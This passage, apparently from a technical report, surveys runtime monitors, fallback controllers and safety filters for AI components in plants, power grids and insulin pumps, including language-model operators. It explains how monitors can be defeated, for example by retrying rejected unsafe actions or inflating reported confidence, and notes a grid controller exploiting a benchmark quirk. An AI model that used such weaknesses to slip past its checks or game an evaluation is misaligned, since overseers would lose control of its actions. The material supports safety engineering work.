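Either controller on its own eventually brings both errors to zero. The AI component halves the pressure error at each step but temporarily disturbs the temperature, and the backup does the opposite. If both errors start at 1 and the controllers take turns at every step, each amplifies the disturbance the other just caused. After four steps, *x* is about 5.6 and *y* about 23.6. If each instead keeps control for five steps at a time, the disturbances have time to die down, and after ten steps *x* is 0.02 and *y* is 0.41.

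The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, the shortest time a controller must stay in charge before the next switch. BCOOLER similarly limits each chiller to one on/off change every two hours. Calculating a dwell time normally requires a good model of the plant. Chekan and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates the dwell time from operating data, and they prove limits on the estimate's error.

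A dwell time must never delay a switch to the backup, since the plant may be about to leave the recoverable set. The designer therefore has to apply it only to the switch back to the AI component. In the example above, it is enough for the backup to keep control for at least six steps, even if the AI component then has control for only one step before the monitor intervenes again.

### Filters that change the action

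When the AI component proposes an unacceptable action, Simplex replaces the component completely. A safety filter instead picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula for how much room the plant has left before it reaches a limit. The filter allows this room to shrink, but the maximum rate falls to zero as the plant approaches the limit.

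Suppose the tank gets a new inlet valve that responds almost instantly. The designer now only needs to allow for the sensor error, so the reading must stay below 9.8 m. A simple barrier rule might be

rise in m/s ≤ 0.01 × (9.8 − reading).

If the AI component proposes to raise the tank level at 0.015 m/s when the reading is 8.0 m, the rule allows up to 0.018 m/s and the filter changes nothing. At 9.0 m the rule allows only 0.008 m/s, so the filter partly closes the valve. At 9.8 m the rule allows no rise. With the old valve and its 70-second delay, this rule would be unsafe, and the filter would have to use a prediction of the level 70 seconds ahead.

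Shielding applies a similar idea to systems with a limited number of states and actions. For each state, engineers work out in advance which actions are acceptable, and the shield blocks the others. A shield for a pump might block the "fill" command whenever the tank is nearly full.

A filter usually keeps more of the AI component's benefit than a full switch, and it avoids a sudden change of controller. But it needs a good model of how each action affects the plant, and it leaves a possibly faulty component in control within the filter's limits. A component with a serious fault could hold the tank just below its limit for days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* adds that filters can also chatter, and favours Simplex for real-time systems with limited computing power. The two approaches work well together, since a filter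 can make small corrections and the plant can switch to the backup when no acceptable action is left or when the corrections become large and frequent.

Sharing information between the two controllers can also prevent needless fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the backup sends limited information to the complex controller so that it makes fewer proposals that the monitor has to reject. This helps as long as the information flows only in that direction, because a backup that relied on the complex controller's view of the plant would share its mistakes.

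### Can the monitor make any AI component safe?

If the monitor blocks every unsafe action, it shouldn't matter what proposes the actions. A plant could then replace its AI component with a newer model every month without redoing the safety analysis. This is the main attraction of runtime assurance for machine learning. The draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when the claim is true.

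They require the monitor to produce a set of permitted actions in which every single action is safe. The AI component may then choose freely from the set, and if it proposes anything else, the certified fallback takes over. It must have no other route to the actuators. Under these conditions, the probability that the plant ever breaks its safety limits during a given period is at most

Γ + Σε + η.

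Γ is the probability that the plant's true state is ever outside the range of possible states the monitor computes. Σε is the sum, over all decisions, of the probability that the monitor computes the permitted set incorrectly. η is the probability that the original safety analysis fails, for example because the backup doesn't work as designed. None of these terms depends on the AI component, so the limit holds even if the component is deliberately trying to cause harm, though a bad component will make the plant switch to the backup more often.

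The middle term, Σε, is a good reason to use fixed calculations in the monitor instead of another learned model, because a fixed rule that engineers have proved correct adds nothing to it. A plant that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. If a learned monitor has a 0.01% chance of a mistake each time, Σε reaches about 2.9% in a single day.

Many systems check proposals one at a time, and this can fail badly when the AI component is allowed to try again. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions. If the component keeps proposing unsafe actions and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

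1 − 0.95^*k*

after *k* attempts. This is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The component doesn't need to be malicious, since retrying after a rejection is a normal way to use a language model. If the check makes the same error every time, retries add no risk, but a designer can't count on that without evidence.

Wan and colleagues also warn against skipping the check when the AI component reports high confidence. A component that always reported maximum confidence could then take any action unchecked. Reported confidence can safely be used to rule out actions that the monitor would otherwise permit.

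### When two situations look the same

The guarantee depends on the monitor having a roughly accurate estimate of the plant's state. If the level sensor shows a steady 8.0 m, the reading may be correct, in which case the plant can safely add more water. But the sensor may also be stuck and the tank almost full.

Wan and colleagues prove that no monitor can get around this problem by being cleverer. Let *α* be the probability that the monitor permits filling when the tank is almost full, and *β* the probability that it forbids filling when the tank really is at 8.0 m. Let *δ* measure how different the two situations look to the monitor, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if it can always tell them apart. Then

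*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

If the situations look identical, a monitor that permits filling 95% of the time when it is safe must also permit it at least 95% of the time when it is dangerous. Adding a cheap, separate float switch near the top of the tank that works 98% of the time raises *δ* to about 0.98. *α* and *β* can then add up to as little as 0.02, so the switch can reduce these errors far more than a better algorithm could here.

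Engineers can also make the dangerous situation impossible, for example with an overflow pipe large enough for the full inflow. Alternatively, the monitor can restrict the AI component to actions that are safe in both situations, such as closing the inlet. If no such action exists, the monitor has to switch to the backup. But a backup that reads the same stuck sensor would be wrong too, so a float switch, which detects the level itself, is often a better backup than a more sophisticated controller.

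Having many sensors also makes it less likely that every measurement is within its stated range. If each of a plant's 13 measurements is within range 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all 13 are within range only about 51% of the time. A monitor therefore needs a range that covers all the measurements together, which will be wider and leave the AI component less freedom.

The analysis is mathematically sound, but it assumes that the most difficult engineering is already done, namely working out which actions are safe in which states and providing a reliable backup. It also assumes a single monitor between the AI component and the plant, whereas a large plant may have several monitors without access to one another's decisions.

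### Language models as plant operators

Researchers have recently started using language models as the unverified controller. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) concludes that language models are rarely suitable for controlling equipment directly. It limits that use to slow plants and describes the models' competence as "real but uneven". In most experiments, the model does a human operator's job instead. It reads alarms, changes setpoints and starts spare pumps, while conventional controllers run the individual loops.

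Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz at Imperial College London have run a series of these experiments. In the first, *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024), one agent proposed an action to regulate a simulated temperature, a second checked it, and a third rewrote the instructions if the check failed. Their *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) tested this loop on two tasks.

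The first task was to find a route from a fault back to normal operation on a map of plant states and permitted transitions. The models tried 20 random maps of each size, from 4 states to 25. GPT-4o found a valid route on its first attempt in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on map size, and always found one within five retries. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, succeeded on its first attempt in only 25% of cases on the larger maps. With five retries, it reached just 30% on maps with 20 or more states, partly because it kept proposing routes that the checker had already rejected. A standard search algorithm solves such problems every time, so the task tests the checking loop more than it justifies using a language model.

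In the second task, the models had to hold the average temperature of two small heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. On real hardware, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a standard feedback controller. The gap was wider in simulation, with errors of 0.62 and 0.21 degrees. The newer GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5 in simulation, with an error of 0.82 degrees. Some of the mistakes were in basic physics, such as when one model gave both heaters equal power even though one heater was already hotter, and another ignored heat loss. Over 30 seconds, one model's temperature prediction drifted 3.3 degrees above the correct value.

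The models were also slow. On the real heaters, they took 34 seconds on average to settle on an action and 73 seconds at worst. The heaters kept changing meanwhile, so the readings no longer matched the model's predictions, which led to more retries. In the tank from earlier, a monitor that waited 73 seconds for the model before calling the backup would have to switch at about 6.9 m instead of 8.4 m. It makes more sense for the monitor to call the backup immediately, and to wait for the model only while the plant is well inside the recoverable set.

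The design falls back to a cautious controller or a person when the retries run out, but the experiments tested only the retries. When those ran out, the system kept its last attempt in the route-finding task and applied the best available action in the heater task, which was harmless in a laboratory. The models are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The delay and the untested fallback would still matter with a better model.

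Later versions rely more on the checks. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) test each recovery plan against the plant's interlocks, operating limits and a simulation before it can reach the equipment. If the agents find no acceptable plan within a fixed time, a separate safety system takes over. The researchers report that small language models found valid plans quickly enough in simulations of a mixing unit and a chemical reactor. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) presents the same approach as a general method, in which the model only proposes plans and something outside it always checks them.

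### Which checks work?

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several kinds of check on the same simulated plant, which turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. The plant had eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions that the agent could not bypass. The agent could change setpoints, reduce the feed, start spare pumps and request a few emergency operations. It faced 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that read too low.

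The agent could make up to four proposals for each decision. With GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, making a new decision as often as every five minutes, the results were as follows:

| Check on each proposal | If no proposal passes | Scenarios that ended in a plant stop |
|---|---|---|
| No agent at all | – | 18 of 20 |
| Valid command within the allowed range | No command | 9 |
| Approval by a second call to the same language model | No new command | 11 |
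| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | Best proposal that improves on doing nothing, if any | 5 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | No new command | 5 |
| The same rules plus a simulation | No new command | 6 |

Asking the model to check its own work did not help. The second call accepted some proposals that led to a stop and rejected others that might have prevented one. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that two calls to the same model may make the same mistakes, as BCOOLER's ten networks could. The result was similar with Llama 3.2, which had 13 stops without a check, 15 with the language-model judge and 7 with fixed rules. Each scenario was run only once per setting, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. But the fixed rules and the simulation outperformed the judge by a large enough margin, and with different enough models, that their advantage is worth taking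 seriously.

The strong result for the fixed rules is surprising, because they don't predict what an action will do. They check, for example, that a sensor reading supports the action and that the agent has followed the operating procedure. They don't count the model's own diagnosis as evidence, which is sensible because GPT-5 nano ranked a real fault first in only 15 of the 20 scenarios.

In four scenarios the column's condenser lost its cooling, and no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz tried kept the plant running. Five stops is therefore close to the best result we could expect from single actions. In those four cases the plant had already left the agent's recoverable set, and the right response was to let the safety functions shut it down.

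In this test, the safety functions stop the plant to prevent an accident, so the experiment mainly measures how well an agent avoids the loss from falling back, *F* in the earlier calculation. It provides much less evidence about *L*, the loss from a wrong action, because the independent safety functions were there to catch the worst mistakes. Removing them on the strength of these results would be a serious error.

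The simulation also made the task easier for the agents than it would be in a real plant. Its clock stopped while the model was thinking, and the simulated checks used an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator has. In one scenario, a pump failure stops the plant after 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software took about two minutes to confirm the same fault, which would leave less than five minutes to diagnose it, choose an action, check it and wait for it to take effect. The next experiment should keep the clock running and use an imperfect model of the plant. *ADMITBench* (2026), which offers a common format for evaluating proposed actions, notes that no one has yet made comparisons across independently developed plants.

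### What a model's stated confidence is worth

Both the language-model judge and the fixed rules in *OperAItor* require a confidence level. There is little published evidence on whether such levels are calibrated when language models operate plants. The judge's approval was not a reliable sign that an action would help, which is a reason to doubt that they are.

The existing tests are also too small to settle the question. Even if an agent handled 20 independent scenarios without a mistake, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Engineers would have to repeat the trials whenever the operator changed the model or its instructions.

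Until someone does this work, a plant should use the controller's stated confidence only to add caution. Low confidence can trigger the backup or a call to a person. The plant should also limit retries, because even the four attempts that *OperAItor* allows would raise the 5% error rate in the earlier example to about 19%.

### Safeguarded AI

Verifying a monitor and a backup takes a lot of expert work, which is one reason few plants have them for their AI components. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme, Safeguarded AI, to make this kind of verification possible with much less work. When ARIA published its original plan in early 2024, it hoped to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical safety guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

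ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to software tools that help AI agents write and check mathematical proofs. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 update to the programme's plan, gives two reasons for the change: AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) named a formally verified firewall as its leading candidate for an early demonstration. The firewall would protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use instead of dedicated wires. It would help keep a plant secure, but it wouldn't determine how an AI component should handle a doubtful sensor reading.

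Control systems remain a later goal. Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify as a single system, which is the Simplex design under another name. Possible uses include grid balancing, water treatment and medical devices. Because a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, the plan is to have AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy for a small, trusted program to check. The programme ends in late 2027, and as of May 2026 ARIA had not allocated all the money for applications. Plant owners who want a verified backup in the next few years should plan to build it with existing methods.

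Proofs that are easier to produce would be valuable, but they would still cover only the plant that the engineers described. A proof that the tank never overflows if the monitor switches at 8.4 m assumes that the water rises by no more than 0.02 m/s. If a contractor later installs a larger pump that raises it by 0.03 m/s, the proof is still correct, but the tank can overflow because the safe switch level is now 7.7 m. Ammann's plan includes software that compares incoming readings with the mathematical model during operation. This check could raise an alarm the first time the water rose faster than the model allows, but the alarm would help only if the water was still low enough for the backup to work.

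## Power-grid controllers that hand back control or call an operator

An operator can drain a tank or halt a train, but switching off an electricity grid causes the harm that grid controllers are supposed to prevent. In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the grid lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within five seconds, and *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) puts the number of people affected at over 50 million. When an AI component's output is in doubt, a conventional controller, a person or both need to take over and keep the power on.

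### Flows, voltage and frequency

According to *Assured autonomy* (2025), grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand, hold line flows and voltages within limits, and keep the system stable after credible failures. The time available for a fallback differs greatly between these requirements.

A line that carries too much current overheats, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. Its power then shifts to other lines. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts (MW) and each is carrying 70. If one fails, the other has to carry 140 and will soon disconnect too, unless someone reduces the flow. Blackouts can spread across a grid this way. A moderate overload may leave several minutes before the line disconnects, which is sometimes enough time for a person to help.

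Voltage has to stay near its nominal value at every point on the grid, within 5% in both designs described below. Voltage depends on local conditions, so a controller can balance the grid as a whole and still break a voltage limit at the end of one long line.

Frequency leaves the least time. It is normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and it falls when demand exceeds generation, because the spinning generators slow down as they make up the difference. At first it falls at a rate of roughly

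*f*₀*s* / 2*H*,

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, *s* is the shortfall as a share of generating capacity, and *H* is the inertia, the number of seconds for which the rotating machines could supply full power from their stored energy. With *f*₀ = 60 Hz, *s* = 5% and *H* = 3.1 seconds, the frequency falls by about 0.48 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 59.4 Hz in 1.2 seconds, and around that level automatic equipment starts to cut off customers. No operator could diagnose and correct a fault that quickly, so frequency control needs an automatic fallback.

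### Yielding to an optimiser when the networks disagree

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI component for a distribution network, the lower-voltage part of a grid that delivers power to homes and businesses. The component controls local generator output, battery charging and voltage-regulating equipment. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation. In unfamiliar conditions, it hands control to an optimal-power-flow solver, a conventional program that computes the cheapest settings within the network's modelled limits.

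An ensemble of neural networks estimates how well each action will turn out. Each network predicts a range of outcomes as well as an average. This lets Zhang separate aleatoric uncertainty, measured by the average variance within the predictions, from epistemic uncertainty, measured by the disagreement between them:

EU = (1/*B*) Σ *W*(*P*ᵢ, *P*\*)².

Here *P*ᵢ is one of *B* predicted distributions, *P*\* is their average, and *W* is the distance between two distributions. If the predictions all have the same shape, EU is the variance of their means.

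Suppose four networks each predict an action's cost with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The aleatoric uncertainty is 400 and the epistemic uncertainty is zero, because the cost will vary but all four predictions are the same. If the means are instead 60, 90, 110 and 140, each with a standard deviation of 5, the aleatoric uncertainty is 25 but the epistemic uncertainty is 850. A fallback makes sense in the second case.

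Each trained ensemble needs its own threshold because the EU score is not a probability and its scale varies between ensembles. To set the threshold, Zhang takes simulated states not used in training and keeps the critical states, which are those where the AI component does clearly worse than a reference controller, either by costing more or by breaking limits. The designer then chooses what fraction of these critical states the monitor may miss.

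For example, suppose there are 200 critical states and the permitted miss rate is 5%. The designer ranks the states from lowest to highest EU score and sets the threshold at the 11th score. The solver takes over whenever the score is at or above the threshold, so it covers 190 of the critical states. The monitor misses the 10 with the lowest scores.

The 5% miss rate applies only to the states used to set the threshold. Even if later critical states came from the same conditions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9% by chance. New conditions can raise it much further. Zhang's critical states come from invented days with load surges, losses of solar power, price spikes and similar stresses. An ageing cable might create equally harmful states on which the networks agree, just as BCOOLER's ten networks could share an error. If 40 out of 200 such states scored below the threshold,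 the miss rate would be 20%, and the monitor would not show the increase.

The rule also takes no account of harmless states, so it does not limit needless fallbacks. These may have been common in Zhang's tests, where the solver took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes with a permitted miss rate of 10%. This removed 94% of the extra constraint cost that the AI component incurred in critical states compared with the reference. With a permitted miss rate of 20%, the solver took over in 61.5% of episodes and 88% of the extra cost was removed. Many of the test conditions were deliberately unfamiliar, so the solver would probably take over less often in ordinary operation.

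All of these results come from simulations. Zhang used a 20-kilovolt test network with two substations and an adapted European low-voltage test network with 907 connection points. The closed-loop results are for the low-voltage network, where the AI component outperformed six other learning methods, but an offline predictive controller used as a benchmark broke no limits and had slightly lower costs.

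Zhang also compared the EU score with simpler checks for unfamiliar inputs. The simpler checks were about as good at telling unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones, but the EU score was much better at identifying which conditions would cause trouble. Its rank correlation with the AI component's lost reward was 0.61 (1 would be a perfect match), while the simpler checks had correlations between −0.16 and −0.22. This is the best argument for the method, because many unfamiliar conditions are harmless and falling back in all of them would be wasteful.

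A solver that can run in three-quarters of episodes could presumably run in all of them, so the AI component is worth including only if it improves on the solver. It might do so by planning ahead. Zhang's solver minimises the cost of the current step only, so it could empty a battery in the afternoon that the network will need in the evening. This also makes it a poor fallback for long periods.

### Checking an action before it reaches the generators

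Zhang's monitor depends on the AI component's own uncertainty and does not check whether an action would overload a line. The monitor in Shamseldein's *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) checks the predicted effects of each action, as in the runtime assurance designs described earlier, and ignores the component's confidence.

The AI component is a decision transformer, a neural network of the type used in language models. It learned to predict the next control action from simulated records of grid states and actions. Its job, like that of today's automatic generation control, is to adjust generator setpoints until the frequency and the flows between regions return to their targets. It proposes new setpoints for 48 generators ten times a second.

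The monitor begins with the line flows. For each line, it computes

new flow ≈ measured flow + Σ *h*ᵢΔ*P*ᵢ,

where Δ*P*ᵢ is the proposed change in generator *i*'s output and *h*ᵢ is the share of that change that would appear on the line. Suppose a line with a limit of 600 MW is carrying 560. Generator A has a share of 0.3 and generator B a share of −0.1. Raising A by 150 MW and lowering B by the same amount adds 45 + 15 = 60 MW, which brings the line to 620 MW, so the monitor rejects the action. The formula is an approximation, and Shamseldein recommends a safety margin of about 10 MW to cover its errors.

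If an action passes, a simulation then predicts the grid's frequency over the next second. The monitor rejects the action if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. If either check fails, conventional regulation sets the generators for that step. The whole process takes about 10 milliseconds.

Shamseldein tested the design in simulation on a simplified 140-node model of the grid in northeastern North America. To imitate a grid with more wind power, Shamseldein replaced the 14 largest generators with wind turbines, which lowered the inertia from about 5.2 seconds to 3.1. Over 22 runs of 40 seconds each, the system fell back on conventional regulation in 0.78% of decisions, or about 69 times.

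The main result is a reduction of more than 99% in the accumulated area control error, which measures how far the grid has strayed from its frequency and exchange targets. The percentage could mislead, as Shamseldein acknowledges, because the error under conventional regulation was already tiny. The simulation also enforced the balance of supply and demand at every step, so the frequency stayed close to normal under both controllers. The lowest frequency was the same for both, and the AI component's dispatch cost about 2% more.

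The fallback rate changed enormously with the amount of inertia:

| Reduction in inertia | Inertia | Decisions that fell back on conventional regulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 s | 99.9% |
| 15% | 4.1 s | 99.9% |
| 30% (the main test case) | 3.1 s | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.1 s | 11.5% |

Shamseldein explains that the component had learned on the grid with 30% less inertia and made unsuitable proposals elsewhere. But that explanation doesn't fit well with the training data, which covered inertias from 3 to 8 seconds, a range that includes the two cases with near-total fallback but not the 50% case. A separately retrained version of the component fell back in 95% to 100% of decisions when Shamseldein varied the time between them. The grid stayed within the monitored limits throughout, which suggests the fallback works well. But a figure such as 0.78% applies only to one trained model in one set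 of conditions, so an owner couldn't plan around it.

The monitor also can't detect regions of the grid swinging against each other, because its frequency check treats all the generators as one rotating machine. This matters because a separate stability analysis found that conventional regulation damps these swings but the AI component leaves them unchanged. Shamseldein cautions that the analysis can't fully represent the component's behaviour, and plans to add a check for such swings.

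Losing a line is among the most important events for a grid controller to handle, but the tests provide little evidence about it. Of 20 simulated line failures, 19 had no usable result because the power-flow calculation did not converge. All 20 simulated generator failures produced results, with fallback rates of about 1%. The tests didn't include delayed or corrupted measurements.

The algorithm also has no minimum dwell time, so it can switch between the two controllers every tenth of a second. Several quick switches in a row could be a problem even if the average rate is low, so a designer should test for that separately. It would make sense to combine the two designs by running physical checks on every action and also falling back when epistemic uncertainty is high.

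### Calling an operator before failure

When a line is overloaded, there may be time to call a person. In 2021, the French transmission operator RTE and its partners ran a competition to test whether AI agents could do this early enough. The competition was part of a series called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) and attracted 100 participants. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

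Each agent operated a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. It could switch lines, rearrange connections within substations and change the output of power plants. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day. A week ended early if any customer lost power, and the agent was supposed to raise an alarm beforehand and identify which of three areas was in trouble.

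To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget, a simple model of how much attention an operator has to spare. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in a row, but would then have to wait about 16 hours for the next. Real control rooms are busier. *Building smarter grids with AI*, a presentation on EU projects, reports that systems at the Portuguese network operator E-REDES produce up to 200 alarm messages a minute during outages, and that only about 10% of the company's 8.6 million historical records were relevant.

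An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. The organisers judged 35 minutes ideal, since an operator needs time to study the problem, while a much earlier warning is too vague. The published scores fit the formula

100 × *A* × [1 − ((35 − *m*)/25)²],

where *m* is the warning time in minutes and *A* is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but that version does not reproduce its own results.) A warning 20 minutes ahead scores 64 in the right area and 43 in a wrong one. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200, and a completed week scored 100, so agents had no reason to fail on purpose. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

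The two leading agents, xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner, xd_silly, gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and SupremaciaChina before four. Only one of these nine alarms named the right area, a figure inferred from the published scores. In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the nearest alarm came 10 minutes before the failure, too late to count. This often happened after the opponent had disconnected a major line.

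The winner used a neural network to search for sequences of up to four actions, simulated the best ones, and raised an alarm only if none would clear the overload. SupremaciaChina reacted more quickly to any overload, and used a learned model alongside its rules to estimate whether an alarm was appropriate. It had less than one alarm left in its budget 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one January week, SupremaciaChina raised an alarm 75 minutes before a blackout and then had no budget for another. The winner found four actions that got the grid through the same difficulty, and kept it running until almost the end of the week.

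Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios when combined with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 with a more capable agent. Simulating the loss of each vulnerable line in advance raised these figures to 21 and 13. The capable agent solved many of the problems that set off the rule, so needless alarms used up the budget, and its remaining failures were harder to foresee. This is a difficulty for any system that is supposed to call a person when it reaches its limits, because as the controller improves and fails less often, its failures may become harder to predict.

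Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough. The competition also tested only the agents' alarms and not the operator's response, because no operator took part and the alarms had no effect on the simulated grid. Even a perfectly timed alarm would help only if the operator could find a solution in the remaining half hour.

### Grid agents since the competition

*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) used about 40,000 data points from the failed runs of three agents to predict failures. In 87% of cases, its best model correctly predicted whether the grid would survive. Because failures are rare, false alarms would outnumber correct ones, as with the runtime monitor in the earlier example. If the model is equally accurate at predicting failure and survival, and 10 of every 1,000 situations lead to failure, about one alarm in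 16 would be correct.

*RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for learned grid controllers, found that common reinforcement-learning methods struggled without rules based on human expertise. Its results also suggest that when a controller has no useful action to take, leaving the grid's connections as they are works better than restoring the original layout, at least on these simulated grids.

The main successor to the competition is AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027. Its partners include RTE and the grid operator TenneT. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official progress report, covers work up to September 2025, including methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty and predicting failure. It also lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for assessing operators' workload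 and trust.

The project's 2026 L2RPN challenge scored entrants only on operating costs and the use of renewable energy, so they did not have to raise alarms to score well. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test. It generates candidate actions with conventional methods, simulates each one over the next 10 minutes and chooses the best, without using a learned decision rule. In the validation and final phases, 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds.

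Part of this success depends on a quirk of the benchmark. The opponent cancels an attack if one of the lines it can target in that region is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In local tests, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62. Without this tactic, the controller still completed 679 of 764 scenarios, compared with 706 with it, so most of its performance didn't depend on the tactic. On a real grid, keeping these lines disconnected would reduce spare capacity without providing this protection.

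The local tests are also relevant to designs that fall back on an optimiser, as Zhang's does. A conventional optimiser running alone completed only 70 of the 764 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed with no action at all. Most of its failures came from setting changes in generation that the plants couldn't deliver. The same optimiser was still valuable inside the full controller, which simulated its proposals before using them. Removing it reduced the number of completed scenarios from 706 to 631. Zhang used a different solver on a different kind of network, so the low figure may not apply there, but it is a good reason to test a fallback on its own and to check its outputs as strictly as those of the AI component.

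Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried learned components, including models that predicted which actions would keep the grid running for the next 3 to 17 hours. These models ranked a better action above a worse one only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This task is harder than giving 35 minutes' warning of a failure, and other models might do better. Still, the result suggests that a grid agent shouldn't use its long-range estimate of whether it can keep the grid running to decide when to call an operator.

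### Use in live control rooms

Conventional automation already acts on live grids without waiting for approval. Automatic generation control adjusts power plants continuously, and protection equipment disconnects overloaded lines. In the documented cases, learned controllers do not yet act on live grids without approval. Shamseldein describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in real control rooms as "virtually non-existent".

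The AI tools now offered to control rooms mostly give advice. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that GAIA, an AI agent for grid operations, leaves final decisions to human dispatchers. The German engineering association VDE (2026) describes GridCompanion, an assistant from the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST that helps control-room staff with their analyses but does not intervene in the grid. GridCompanion runs on the operator's own computers, so it needs no outside connection.

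According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the AI4REALNET project intends to move its assistant from simulation to real operation and have it alert the operator when limited data rule out full autonomy. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation of the project's software, lists failure prediction and uncertainty estimates among the software's alarm functions, and gives April 2026 as the planned date for bringing the components together on a computer at RTE. For now, an advisory tool can withhold a doubtful recommendation with little harm, as long as the operator still has the time and the conventional tools to work without it.

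## Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode

The grid assistants leave decisions to a trained operator who is awake and at work, but an automatic insulin pump with doubtful data has to alert its wearer, who may be asleep or a young child. The best-documented example is Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial pump to adjust background insulin automatically, which US regulators approved in 2016.

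The 670G uses conventional control, not machine learning, but it is relevant here because many people have lived with its fallback. *Real-World Minimed™ 670G System Use and Glycemic Outcomes*, by Vigersky, Stone and colleagues, reports that use in the United States grew to more than 180,000 people. A pump with a learned controller could use the same fallback, and its wearers would probably react similarly.

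### Too much insulin and too little

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. They replace it with a steady background supply (basal insulin) and larger doses at meals (boluses). The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too much insulin makes glucose fall, which can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Too little makes it rise, and after several hours without any insulin the blood can become dangerously acidic. So neither stopping the pump nor running it fast is a safe default.

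The 670G has a sensor under the skin, a pump and an algorithm. In Auto Mode, it adjusts the basal rate every five minutes, as *Current Diabetes Technology* explains. Engineers call it a hybrid closed loop because the user still has to enter meals.

*Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* identifies the algorithm as a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a type common throughout industry. The controller calculates the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how far it has been from the target over time, and how fast it is changing. This version also gives less insulin when earlier doses are still active.

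Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016) point out in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* that the risks are asymmetric, that disturbances are fast, and that the controller can act in only one direction, since the pump can add insulin but can't remove it. A person can therefore leave the recoverable set while glucose is still normal, because insulin already delivered goes on working for hours. The remedy then is to eat sugar, which the pump can't provide.

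### From automatic dosing to a fixed rate

When its data are doubtful, the 670G stops adjusting the dose and delivers insulin at a constant rate. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* explains that the pump bases this rate on the wearer's past insulin delivery and ignores current sensor readings. The user can't change it. Five conditions trigger the switch:

| Trigger | What the user must do |
|---|---|
| Auto Mode at its minimum delivery for 2½ hours | Enter a blood glucose reading |
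| Auto Mode at its maximum delivery for 4 hours | Enter a blood glucose reading |
| Signs that the sensor is reading too low | Enter a blood glucose reading |
| A blood reading that differs from the sensor's by 35% or more | Enter another reading, or calibrate the sensor if the pump asks |
| No sensor data for more than 5 minutes | Nothing if the signal soon returns; calibrate if the calibration has expired |

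If the problem persists for 90 minutes, the pump goes into manual mode. Replacing the sensor also puts it in Safe Basal for up to 90 minutes.

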